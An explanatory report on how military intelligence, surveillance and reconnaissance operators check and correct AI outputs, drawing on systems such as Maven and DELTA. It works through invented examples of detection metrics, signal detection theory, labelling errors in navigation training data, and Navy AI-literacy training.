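# How military intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance operators should learn to check and correct AI outputs

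## ISR work with AI, and how checking is measured

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the military work of collecting information about an area or an adversary and preparing it for commanders to use. The information may come from people, such as informants, or from physical sensors, such as drone cameras. Armed forces now process much of the sensor data with AI systems, which find objects in imagery, suggest what they are, summarise reports and propose where to look next. These systems make mistakes, which armed forces rely on operators to catch. Operators here include imagery analysts, sensor operators and the soldiers who supervise drones and ground robots. Following a single image through this work helps show what operators need to know.

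### One image, from question to report

Suppose a brigade commander wants to know whether rocket launchers have moved into a wooded valley. Staff usually write the question down as an information requirement, and a collection manager works out which sensor could provide the information and when it is free. The US Army divides the work that follows into collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination (Bakdash, Pizzocaro and Preece, 2014, *Human Factors in Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance*). During collection, a drone films the valley. Processing turns the recording into something a person can view, with a time and a position, and may cut a large image into smaller tiles. During exploitation, an analyst sees a long shape under netting, compares it with last week's picture of the same clearing, asks whether anyone has intercepted radio traffic nearby, and writes down a judgement.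 Dissemination sends that judgement to the commander and any neighbouring unit that needs it.

Many things can go wrong along this path without any AI. Bakdash and his co-authors interviewed fourteen US Army soldiers who had worked with ISR on deployment. The soldiers said they almost never got useful intelligence unless somebody had first stated what they were looking for. Some called themselves experts on what the sensors could do, while others admitted that they should have known but did not. Lowering the classification of a report so that a coalition partner could read it could take weeks or months. The sample is small, and the interviews predate the systems described below. Still, the first two problems matter for checking, because an operator who does not know the original question, or how small an object the camera can resolve, has little to compare an AI output against.

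### Where AI now enters

The pressure to automate comes from the volume of imagery. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes this estimate and describes the platform the Pentagon has adopted to deal with the problem.

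The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. Palantir, a data company, is the system's main software integrator. The system shows drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen considerably. Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists six baseline capabilities: battlespace management, target management, planning and execution, computer-vision detections, help with disclosing intelligence to allies, and generative AI. These capabilities give operators a few kinds of output, and each kind can be wrong in its own way.

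The most familiar AI output is the detection, in which a computer-vision model marks a region of an image or video frame as containing something of interest. In Maven, a yellow box surrounds a possible target, and blue outlines show friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. A detector can mistakenly draw a box around a pile of logs. It can also miss a launcher, in which case there is no box on the screen for the operator to check.

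The box comes with a label, which in machine learning is the description of an image, or part of one, that a model learns from. A machine-suggested label is one that a model proposes and a person accepts, changes or rejects. Maven's interface has a function for this human validation. CSIS writes that analysts remain responsible for validation, that the platform makes it "quick and straightforward", and that users can therefore speed up targeting decisions without losing analytical rigour. The last claim needs a figure to support it, such as the share of wrong labels that analysts catch, but CSIS gives none.

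Maven's newer outputs include summaries generated by large language models, which learn from huge bodies of text and produce text in reply to a request. The models condense documents for users and answer questions about them. Defense officials say the system handles about six million pages a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the US agency for imagery and mapping, has said that language models can also take in thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time. A summary built that way carries over every false detection. It can also mislead by omission, and an operator can find an omission only by opening the source documents, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

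Other AI outputs suggest what to do. An analyst can ask an assistant in ordinary language for possible courses of action. Maven ranks the aircraft or weapons that could go to a target, and its users compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. AI on a drone or ground robot may suggest where to search or which path to take. These suggestions are seldom simply true or false, so the operator judges whether a better option exists. The operator usually never learns how the rejected option would have turned out.

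The number of people who receive these outputs has grown quickly. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. At a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a Pentagon official linked the rise to the Iran campaign. In October the Marine Corps opened the platform to all of its commands, including reserves. Maven's spread beyond the intelligence branch is deliberate. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, says its first chief fought to bypass intelligence and deliver AI straight to operations. Many people who now look at yellow boxes have presumably never worked as imagery analysts.

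Ukraine's version, DELTA, is a battlefield platform that gathers drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images on a shared digital map, and Germany will be the first country to receive access to it, according to Militarnyi's *Germany First to Gain Access to Ukraine’s DELTA System* (2026). A New York Times report, which the Bulgarian outlet Dnes.bg relays in *Украйна има ново оръжие*, describes the screens in an underground command post. Green marks Russian equipment, blue marks Ukrainian forces, and orange marks cases where friend and foe are hard to tell apart. When a frame turned red around a running Russian soldier, the duty officer typed in the soldier's coordinates. A diamond appeared on the map of every unit in the area, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air.

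Avengers, the detector inside DELTA, processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The ministry's *Over 6,600 enemy targets hit daily in DELTA combat system* puts the total for DELTA at more than 75,000 streams a day. If both figures count streams in the same way, which is not certain, the detector runs on about one stream in twenty, and the rest depend on human viewers alone. One stated purpose of the detector is to lower the risk of errors from fatigue, according to the ministry's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*.

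### The five steps of a check

Checking any of these outputs takes five steps. The operator has to notice that it needs scrutiny, examine independent evidence, decide whether to accept it, correct it if it is wrong, and report the correction to whoever maintains the system. This sequence extends Sheridan and Johannsen's 1976 description of a human supervisor as someone who monitors a system, diagnoses difficulties and intervenes. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still uses that description.

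Wrong outputs are hard to notice because they usually look just like right ones. The yellow box around the log pile has the same outline as the one around the launcher. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, a review of research across many fields, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) point out that AI systems may fail silently and with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions, while people's vigilance drops with fatigue and mental load. DELTA's orange frames are meant to help by showing the operator where to look twice, but they can do so only where the software has low confidence in the outputs it gets wrong. If it misidentifies a friendly vehicle with high confidence, the frame is green and the operator gets no such warning.

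To examine the evidence, an operator looks at something other than the AI output, such as the raw image at full size, last week's picture, an infrared view or a signals report. The independence of this evidence matters more than its quantity. A language model's summary of the morning's detections, for example, is not evidence that any of them was right. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems. This makes other evidence quicker to reach, but it also puts that evidence beside the AI output on one screen, where an operator may mistake two products of the same detector for two separate sightings. DELTA poses a similar problem. According to Digi24's *Delta, cea mai puternică armă a Ucrainei*, an officer who selects a target on the map sees when it was first detected,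 how often units have attacked it and which units did so. This helps units avoid striking a wreck again, but if the first sighting was a mistake, the history shows only who acted on it.

The decision comes next, and it involves weighing the consequences of a mistake as well as the evidence. Reporting a launcher that isn't there wastes a sortie or worse, and missing a real one may lead to the loss of a convoy. If a false marker has already appeared on every nearby unit's map, the officer who removes it also has to reach the people who have acted on it. Feeding the correction back is the least visible step and the easiest to skip in a busy command post. Avengers learned from a dataset of five million annotated battlefield frames, most of them from DELTA, and the ministry keeps adding to it. A correction that reaches such a dataset can improve the next model, rather than only fixing a single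 image in the analyst's notebook.

Each step depends on something beyond the operator's own thinking. A NATO working group, whose conclusions the National Academies summarise, held that a person has meaningful control over an AI system only if they have freedom of choice, can affect what the system does, have time to engage with it, understand the situation well enough, and can predict the system's behaviour. Being able to predict the system's behaviour helps the operator notice problems, and understanding the situation helps them search for evidence. They need freedom of choice to make a real decision, and the time available limits every step.

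People who want better checking propose different remedies because they disagree about which step fails most. Some would teach operators how AI works, because they think the trouble starts with noticing: an operator who has never learned why models fail in snow will not question a detection in snow. Others favor practice with the particular system. They put more weight on the decision, because an operator with only general knowledge has to guess how often this detector is wrong over this terrain. A third group wants operators to keep the skill of doing the task unaided. Their concern is evidence, since an analyst who can no longer read a raw image has nothing of her own to compare with the AI's detection. A fourth group would address the system and the workload first, and argues that operators lack the time, the display or the means to correct anything, however well trained they are. Tom's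 Hardware reports that the director of the US imagery and mapping agency has said Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, which would leave one person reviewing all of them 3.6 seconds for each.

### Four outcomes, and how to count them

An operator can accept or reject an AI output, and the output can be right or wrong, so a check has four possible outcomes. Accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one are both failures. The habit behind the first is called automation bias, the tendency to follow automated outputs without enough independent checking. The habit behind the second is called under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring correct outputs. A single wrong acceptance does not prove automation bias, because an analyst may study a decoy carefully and still take it for a launcher. Rejecting a wrong output does not always correct it either, since an analyst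 may change "tank" to "tractor" on an image of a launcher.

In the valley example, using invented numbers, the drone's imagery is divided into 1,000 tiles, and 20 of them contain a launcher. The AI flags 67 tiles. Eighteen of those contain a launcher, and the other 49 are false alarms.

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, here 18 out of 67, or 27%. Recall is the share of real objects that the system reports, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.41, closer to the lower of the two. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because a detector that never flagged anything would score 98%, while the AI, which is right about 949 tiles out of 1,000, scores 94.9%.

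The Ukrainian ministry says its detector finds 70% of all enemy targets, which is a recall figure. It doesn't give the detector's precision, so outsiders can't tell whether an operator sees one false box for every ten real ones or ten false boxes for every real one. Official sources also differ on what the 70% covers. Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, applies it to enemy vehicles and equipment, which are far easier to spot from the air than infantry.

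A reviewer who sees only the 67 flagged tiles can raise precision to 100% by rejecting all 49 false alarms. She cannot raise recall above 90%, because the two launchers that the AI missed are among the 933 tiles she never opens. Training her better won't change that, so someone also has to check unflagged tiles. Those checks seldom find anything, and a reviewer who opened a random tenth of the unflagged tiles would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing even one of the missed launchers. The same limit applies to feedback, since corrections from flagged tiles provide training data on false alarms for the next model but none on misses.

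Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose this one removes 40 of the 49 false alarms and wrongly discards one real launcher. After attending a lecture on the dangers of trusting AI, she reviews a matching batch, removing 47 false alarms but discarding four real launchers.

| | Launchers reported | False alarms reported | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 18 | 49 | 27% | 90% | 0.41 |
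| Perfect reviewer of flagged tiles | 18 | 0 | 100% | 90% | 0.95 |
| Reviewer before the lecture | 17 | 9 | 65% | 85% | 0.74 |
| Reviewer after the lecture | 14 | 2 | 88% | 70% | 0.78 |

After the lecture, she catches more of the AI's errors and F1 goes up, but she reports three fewer launchers to the commander. F1 weights false alarms and misses equally. For a commander about to send a convoy through the valley, a miss is worse, so the higher F1 doesn't show that the lecture helped.

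Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate two things that the table mixes together. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person tells two kinds of case apart. Criterion, written c, measures how readily she chooses one answer over the other. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overturns and F the share of right outputs that she overturns. Then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that she cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. With this formula, a positive c means that she leans towards accepting the AI's output, and a negative c means that she leans towards overturning it.

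Before the lecture, H is 40/49 and F is 1/18, giving a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about 0.35. Afterwards, H is 47/49 and F is 4/18. Her d′ is still about 2.5, but c has fallen to roughly −0.49. The lecture made her more suspicious of every output but no better at telling bad outputs from good ones. A study that reported only the share of AI errors caught, which rose from 82% to 96%, would have made the lecture look like a success. Any claim that training improves checking therefore needs to count both the wrong outputs that people corrected and the right ones that they wrongly changed.

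The same arithmetic applies to the detector. It flags 90% of the tiles with launchers and 5% of those without, for a d′ of about 2.9. These rates don't depend on how many launchers are in the valley, but precision does. If 200 of 1,000 tiles held a launcher, the same detector would raise 180 true alarms and 40 false ones, a precision of 82%, compared with 27% in the valley. Operators who train on an exercise set with a launcher in every fifth tile will learn to trust the detector's boxes, but on their first real flight nearly three in four boxes will be empty.

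## Labelling images to train a navigation model, and where errors enter

The launcher detector in the valley learned from images in which people had marked launchers, and some of its mistakes came from that training set. An operator who knows how people build such a set can often guess where a model will fail, and can collect images that would help correct it. A ground robot is a good example because its mistakes are easy to see.

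The robot may run two models on the same picture. An object detector identifies the objects in it, and a navigation model works out where the robot can go, often by labelling each patch of ground as drivable or not. A detector built to find vehicles isn't designed to report a fallen log, even though the log can stop the robot.

Developers often train navigation models on labels that name surfaces and objects. *WildOS* (2026), a system that lets a robot search for objects outdoors, started from RUGD, a public set of 7,436 off-road images with 24 classes such as grass and gravel. *WildOS* counted eight classes as drivable (dirt, sand, grass, asphalt, gravel, mulch, rock-bed and concrete) and everything else as not drivable. This saves a great deal of relabelling, but it makes the robot's safety depend on the name of the surface. *STONE Dataset* (2026) points out that a robot can cross some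 stretches of grass or rubble but not others, because they differ in slope, height and roughness.

### From a list of classes to a trained model

Suppose an engineer unit wants a wheeled robot to carry supplies along a forest track. The unit first has to define its classes, and "drivable" is too vague because it doesn't specify the vehicle, the weight of the load or the weather. One labeller marks a deep rut as drivable because a truck could cross it, another marks it as blocked because the robot couldn't, and the model learns a mixture of the two. The easiest way to catch this is to have two people separately label the same fifty images and compare the results before anyone labels the other thousands. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) suggests adding "in-between" labels for unclear cases, which the team can pull out and work on separately.

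The images should come from the robot's own camera, or from one at the same height. A puddle may show its muddy bottom when seen from above, but from knee height it mostly reflects the sky. Ground-level image sets of flood-prone places remain scarce, and many flood-detection studies have relied on aerial pictures, according to *Edge-Based Standing-Water Detection via FSM-Guided Tiering and Multi-Model Consensus* (2026).

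Selecting the images matters as much as collecting them. An hour of video at ten frames a second yields 36,000 images, but all from the same afternoon. If the robot later works in rain, at dusk or on another soil, there is an environment mismatch, which is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in which the model is used. The mismatch can be subtle. In *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026), a four-legged robot's training images included bare dirt on a pathway. The test dirt was from a playground and looked more like sand, and the learning-based comparison models frequently confused the two. A count of "dirt" images would not have revealed this difference. The unit therefore needs to count images by combination of surface, weather, light and site, and look for combinations that have no images.

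When training data lacks examples of a hazard, a model can mistake that hazard for drivable ground. In field trials reported in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025), a learned navigation model called WayFASTER treated a log as drivable and, in another trial, drove into rocks hidden under leaves. A geometry-based method made the opposite mistake near the log, treating the surrounding grass and bushes as obstacles, which left it no path.

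People then draw and name the labels. A loose box includes background, which the model learns as part of the object. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a labeller's box extends past the object by a tenth of its width on each side and a tenth of its height at the top and bottom, the score falls to 1 ÷ 1.44, or 0.69. The equivalent error on terrain is an outline of the track that strays into the ditch. Such edges are hard to draw well, and *A Cross-Scale Decoder with Token Refinement for Off-Road Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports thick or ambiguous transitions between terrain classes in the RUGD dataset. Comparing two people's outlines of the same images shows how much of the looseness comes from the labellers. Checking for wrong names and missing labels requires a fresh look at the image.

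The unit also sets some images aside for testing, and a mistake in choosing them can hide all the other errors. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical. If software sends a random fifth of the frames to the test set, 96% of test frames will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set (1 − 0.2²). The model then scores well on images that nearly match those it trained on. Holding out whole drives or whole sites avoids this. *Scene-Agnostic Traversability Labeling and Estimation via a Multimodal Self-supervised Framework* (2025), for example, used four recorded drives from an off-road dataset for training and validation and kept another for testing. A reported ratio such as 80/20 doesn't show how the developers divided the frames. If a model's score falls sharply once the unit divides the images by drive, near-duplicates were probably inflating the earlier score.

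Training software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. If the labels are consistently wrong, the model learns the same errors. The finished model gives each patch of ground a score between 0 and 1, and the unit sets a threshold above which the robot may drive. A higher threshold means more needless stops and fewer accidents. The unit should choose the threshold using a third group of images, separate from the training and test images, because tuning it on the test images would make the test results look better than they should.

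### A robot that drives into water

In this invented case, the unit films the track in August, labels the images and trains its model on them. The model is right about 918 of the 940 patches of ground (97.7%) in the August drives held back for testing. After rain in October, the robot drives into a flooded dip.

The water looked flat, smooth and bright in the camera image, and in August every surface that looked like that had been firm track. Extra sensors may not help. *FRED* (Malone, Demmel and Glaser, 2026) explains that lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, often gets no reliable return from water. It also cites several reports of autonomous vehicles failing to navigate floodwater safely.

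The August test could not have caught the fault because it contained no water. The unit goes out after the rain, films at six sites and uses two of them only for testing. Those two supply 100 patches of wet but firm ground and 50 of standing water. With these patches added to the August ones, the model's score falls to 93.6%, which still looks respectable. The fault becomes obvious only when the unit splits the results by condition and finds that the model classified 7 of the 50 water patches correctly.

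Before anyone labels the new images, someone should search the old ones for water. If they show none, the training data lacked this condition and new images should help. If they show puddles that the labellers marked as track, more images labelled by the same rule will make the fault worse. It is also worth checking whether a higher threshold would fix the fault. A small increase might have been enough if the water had scored just above the threshold, but the puddles score about 0.9, as high as good track, so a threshold that stopped the robot at water would stop it almost everywhere.

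Suppose the search finds no water. The unit then needs pictures of clear and muddy water, shallow and deep water, and water that reflects open sky or trees. It also needs pictures of things that look like water, such as wet gravel and dark shadows, and of the flooded places when they are dry. Without the dry pictures, a model could learn to recognise the place rather than the water. For their dataset, Malone and his co-authors recorded five sites around Brisbane during flooding in 2025, then drove through them again months later when they were dry. The unit also labels all standing water as not drivable unless someone has measured its depth, since an image seldom shows how deep water is.

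After retraining, the unit runs both models on the same test images at the same threshold.

| Ground in the test images | Patches | Old model right | Retrained model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, drivable | 600 | 588 | 582 |
| Dry, blocked | 340 | 330 | 331 |
| Wet but firm, drivable | 100 | 95 | 71 |
| Standing water, not drivable | 50 | 7 | 44 |
| All | 1,090 | 1,020 (93.6%) | 1,028 (94.3%) |

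The overall score barely changes, even though the robot now stops at 88% of the water patches instead of 14%. It also stops at 29% of the wet but firm ground, up from 5%. If stopping at water counts as a hit and stopping at wet, firm ground as a false alarm, d′ rises from about 0.6 to 1.7. The new model separates water from wet ground better, and it also stops more readily. The next round of image collection should focus on wet, firm ground.

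Fifty patches from only two floods are closer to two trials than fifty, and a third flood may look different. A cautious unit would test the robot slowly at new sites, with someone walking beside it. It could also use software like the off-road system described in *AnyTraverse* (2025), which calls the operator when its confidence in the ground ahead is low or the scene differs from those it has already encountered. This helps with some conditions missing from the data, but a puddle that closely resembles dry track may never trigger a call.

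### How label errors affect models and their scores

Missing labels are the most common error in the best-known public image sets. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four of these sets for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, with at least eleven people judging each object's class. In KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car, they found 22,710 objects without a box, equal to 57% of the boxes already there. Many were small, and the count included areas deliberately left out of the original dataset. For larger objects on which the labellers largely agreed, the figure was 2.4%. Wrong class names were rare in all four sets, at 2.6% or less even on the broader count. Anyone who checks only the existing labels will therefore miss most of the errors.

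These gaps distort test results. Penquitt and colleagues took detectors trained on the original labels and scored them against both the old and the new labels. On KITTI, the average precision of one detector, YOLOv8-L, fell from 74.7 to 26.7 with the new labels. (Average precision combines precision and recall over a range of thresholds, and 100 is perfect.) The score of Grounding DINO, which can search for objects named in ordinary text, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of its supposed false alarms were real objects that nobody had labelled. An operator who reads a vendor's precision figure should ask who labelled the test images and whether they looked for everything. The ranking of detectors stayed largely stable, so an incomplete test can still help someone choose between products.

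The effect of wrong labels on training depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, trained thirteen models on labels from people who were right about 82% of the time. Tested against clean labels, the models scored between 84.5% and 90%, so they were more accurate than the labellers. Many of the labellers' mistakes evidently cancelled out. The result may not carry over to terrain, because the pictures showed everyday things such as cats and trucks, and most of the training methods were designed to cope with bad labels. If every labeller follows a rule that counts puddles as track, the errors won't cancel out, because they all go in the same direction.

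For overhead imagery, the closest evidence comes from buildings damaged in disasters. In Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026), *Looks Can be Deceiving*, 187 people, nearly all school students, labelled 74,128 views of buildings. One reviewer checked each label, then a committee did. The committee still changed 6.9% of the labels on drone images (about 3 cm of ground per pixel), 14.1% on images from crewed aircraft (15 cm) and 20.9% on satellite images (30 cm). The committee may also have been wrong, particularly where the image was too coarse for anyone to be sure. But the pattern suggests that a unit with few reviewers should assign them to its coarsest imagery first, and that one review is often not enough.

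Software can help find the errors. Penquitt and colleagues compared several automated methods, and one of the simplest performed best. It takes the boxes that a detector draws where no label exists and ranks them by the detector's confidence. Its F1 score was 59% on KITTI and 44% on COCO, a set of everyday photographs. A person still has to look at each candidate. Reviewing every unmatched box would find nearly all the errors, but at most about 2% of the boxes would contain one.

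### Wrong labels suggested by a machine

Most large labelling projects now have a model propose the labels and a person correct them. This is faster, but the person starts from the model's answer. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 120 online workers adjusted boxes that a detector had drawn on street scenes. Their changes raised the average overlap with carefully redrawn boxes from 86.9% to 88.3%, but they often adjusted boxes that already fitted and left alone the ones with the least certain edges.

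Half of the workers saw coloured borders, red where the model was uncertain about a box's position and blue where it was certain. This group shifted its effort to the uncertain boxes, reached 89.0% and worked about 7% faster. The gain in quality was small, and across all images it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the initial quality of the model's boxes, though it remained significant on the harder images. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues acknowledge that the colours may also lead people to inspect blue boxes less. The invented robot was confident about its puddles, so this display would have drawn attention away from them.

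The workers could not change the class names, so the experiment did not test whether people accept a wrong name. Some evidence comes from a study of text, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of the mistyped figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but 31% of the errors that required understanding the definitions in the instructions. One suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the accounting rules, and only 21% of people left it unchanged.

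Those last two results matter most for military labelling, where many errors are of this kind. Almost anyone can see that a box marked "truck" contains a tree, but recognising that the truck is a launcher requires knowledge of launchers. However, everyone in the experiment saw a suggestion, so the results don't show how many of the same mistakes people would have made without one.

Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. In the abstract, Beck and colleagues emphasize the errors that this group let through, but the group's accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and a fuller statistical model showed no difference. The extra work mainly lowered the group's threshold for accepting a suggestion. Neither starting with three wrong suggestions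 instead of three right ones nor offering a bonus meaningfully changed how people treated later suggestions.

Suggesting a class name swayed people labelling some image sets but not others. Penquitt and colleagues compared labellers who saw a proposed class with labellers who didn't. The proposals came from another person's earlier labels, not from a model. Seeing the proposal raised the share of votes for that class by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO and by 7 points in Pascal VOC. There was no such rise in KITTI. The effect seems to depend on how ambiguous the objects are, so it could be a problem when labelling blurred vehicles under netting.

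A team can measure how often its reviewers make mistakes by giving them labels it already knows to be right or wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) did this with one annotator and 30 images. The annotator accepted all the correct labels, but also accepted 29% of the wrong ones. The paper then corrects the annotator's later counts with the formula p = (q − f) ÷ (1 − f − m), where p is the corrected share of wrong labels, q is the share of labels the reviewer calls wrong, f is the share of right labels they reject and m is the share of wrong labels they miss. If this annotator judged 10% of a dataset to be wrong, the corrected estimate would be 0.10 ÷ 0.71, or about 14%. The 29% is very uncertain because it comes from one person and so few images, but the test is small enough for any unit to run.

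Experts might resist wrong suggestions better than the online workers in most of these experiments. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions swayed crowd workers on a subjective text task, but it leaves the question about experts to future research.

### Who labels military images

Armed forces need labellers who can recognise equipment, and those people usually have other work. Ukraine has gone furthest in turning ordinary operations into training data. Its Avengers detector was trained mostly on DELTA footage from the same war in which it is used, which should reduce environment mismatch. The size of the dataset does not indicate how many of its labels are correct.

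*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's AI office has named data collection and curation among the tasks that may fall to enlisted personnel. The Navy robotics trainees in the study photographed objects, labelled them and trained a detector. A vague class definition would produce the same errors in every US combatant command if they share a detector, and Katrina Manson told Hendrix that all of them now use the Maven Smart System.

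Operators may also label images without realising it. When an armed force retrains a model on the detections that its operators accepted, each mistake they missed becomes a training label, and the retrained model is more likely to repeat it. Testing that model on accepted detections would not reveal the problem, because the test would contain the same mistakes. People should label at least the test images from the raw picture, without seeing the model's suggestions.

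## The case for teaching operators how AI works

The argument for teaching operators how AI works is that it prepares them for faults they did not encounter while practising with a detector. An operator who understands how training data, thresholds and conditions of use lead to errors can anticipate a fault before anyone has seen it, even in a new system.

### Predicting a fault

Suppose the analyst watching the valley receives a new launcher detector and a page describing its training images, nearly all of which show launchers on open ground in summer. Before using the detector, she can guess that it will miss launchers under netting and be less reliable in snow. She doesn't know how much worse it will be, but she knows where to look first and can ask for an infrared pass along the treeline before she takes a lack of detections to mean that no launchers are there.

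A week later, a software update cuts the number of boxes over the valley from 67 to 24. An analyst who knows about thresholds will ask whether the developers raised the score that a tile needs to get a box, while one who doesn't might conclude that most of the launchers have left or that the detector has improved. Suppose the developers did raise the threshold, and the detector now flags 70% of the tiles with launchers instead of 90%, and 1% of the others instead of 5%. Of the 24 boxes, 14 contain launchers. The detector draws fewer false boxes, but it now misses six launchers instead of two.

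The same knowledge helps when operators use the detector in a different place. An analyst who remembers that precision falls where launchers are rare won't trust its detections in the valley as much as she did at a depot full of launchers.

She might learn all this through practice, but rare faults can take a long time to appear. If a fault affects one output in 1,000, an operator who reviews 500 outputs has only a 39% chance of seeing it. Systems also change before operators get used to them, so months of experience with one version may be a poor guide to the next. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt the most capable general-purpose models within 30 days of release, and those models change every few months, according to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks.

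Operators don't need to become engineers to check and correct AI outputs. The team behind a robotics course for the US Navy found that trainees seem to need to understand code "one level deeper" than the code they change, so that they can tell whether they did their own part correctly. The Office of Naval Research's *Annual Research Compendium*, which describes the course, adds that the same seems to hold for AI. On that principle, an analyst who reads boxes should understand thresholds and training images, and a sergeant who sets the threshold should understand how to build a test set. The compendium gives no data for this, so the principle is best treated as a teacher's rule of thumb.

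One objection is that general knowledge of how AI works gives analysts a reason to doubt almost any output. An analyst who has learned that snow, shadow, netting and low sun all cause errors can find one of them in most images. Like the reviewer after the lecture, she may become more suspicious without getting better at telling which outputs are wrong. She also can't learn from general knowledge how often her particular detector is wrong in shadow, which she needs to know when she has ten seconds to decide.

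A defender of the approach can answer that a good course also teaches when errors are unlikely. The argument therefore depends on how courses affect people's judgement, whether they last six weeks, like the Navy's, or 30 minutes, like a course for intelligence analysts discussed later.

### What US rules require

US intelligence agencies already have to make sure that their staff know something about AI. *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), makes staff accountable for any analysis or decision that draws on AI. They must understand the appropriate use of each AI system they work with, and must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" its findings. Senior officials must identify the basic AI skills that different roles need, and advanced ones where appropriate, and the head of each agency must ensure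 that staff have them. Agencies must also tell users how to give feedback on a system's performance, which is the last step of a check. ODNI still listed the directive as current in July 2026.

These duties don't settle what to teach. The duty to understand each system suggests instruction on particular products, while the duty to have basic skills for each role leaves room for general lessons. The directive sets no syllabus, number of hours or pass mark. Its requirement that staff be "able to" reject a finding is ambiguous. It could mean that they have permission, that the software lets them do it, or that they can recognise a bad finding. An agency could provide the first two without training anyone.

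The U.S. Code's *Requirements and report on workforce needs of intelligence community* requires the Director of National Intelligence to plan how to recruit, retain and train people whose primary duties involve integrating, maintaining or using AI. The plan may not cover analysts who use AI as just one of many tools.

The directive covers the intelligence agencies, so it presumably excludes many of Maven's new users, such as artillery officers in operations centres. According to Bogart and colleagues, the Pentagon's AI office has listed choosing and evaluating models among the possible tasks for enlisted personnel in general. Their only reference for the list is a 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which is older than the AI office, so the list's official standing is hard to judge. The commentary in War on the Rocks claims that the Pentagon lacks operators trained to catch a fluent model's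 fabrications, but it doesn't report how many have had such training.

### A Navy course with six AI modules

In February 2024 the Navy created the robotics warfare specialist, its first new rating, or enlisted specialty, in two decades (Snyder, *Robotics Academy, Navy Partner on Effective Training Program*, 2024). Carnegie Mellon University developed an experimental course for these sailors with the Office of Naval Research.

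People involved in the project argued over whether the course should cover AI at all, because robotics warfare specialists neither write code nor train models. The Office of Naval Research's *Robotics Training and Competition Validation* gives the developers' hypothesis that knowing related subjects would help sailors work out why a robot had gone wrong. An experiment could test this argument for teaching how AI works.

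Bogart and colleagues report on two six-week runs of the course, each with 13 trainees. The first, in summer 2024, had five sailors and eight people from local community colleges. The second, in March 2025, had trainees aged 22 to 40. All the trainees were male, and few had a degree. They spent most of the course building, fixing and driving robots, so AI was a small part of what they learned.

The developers had drawn up eight AI modules after interviewing four researchers who study how people work with AI. They used six:

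- what AI can and cannot do
- the role and quality of data
- limitations, bias, evaluation and troubleshooting
- hardware
- computer vision
- ethics, the limits of data, and fairness

They left out language models and decision support, which they considered less relevant to robots. An ISR course would need both, since ISR operators now receive summaries and recommendations as well as detections.

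Each module began with a short quiz. Trainees then worked through a project in a simulated environment, where they operated an AI system and made decisions with it, and applied the lesson to a Navy problem. They finished by retaking the quiz. Each quiz had one question in the first run and five in the second.

### Two ways to test what trainees know

Teaching people how AI works can mean general AI literacy, which covers what AI is and how it behaves in any setting, or job-based instruction, which starts with a task and teaches the AI knowledge that the task requires. Bogart and colleagues ended up with a test of each kind, although they had intended the job-based one only as part of a competition.

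Their general test came from a questionnaire written for university students. One question asked which of four research fields is also a subfield of AI (natural language processing). Other questions were outdated, including one that assumed people understand irony better than AI does. After the first run, the researchers dropped 17 questions and wrote 13 new ones about topics such as evaluating outputs and matching tools to tasks. The revised test still mostly measured how well people remembered and understood facts.

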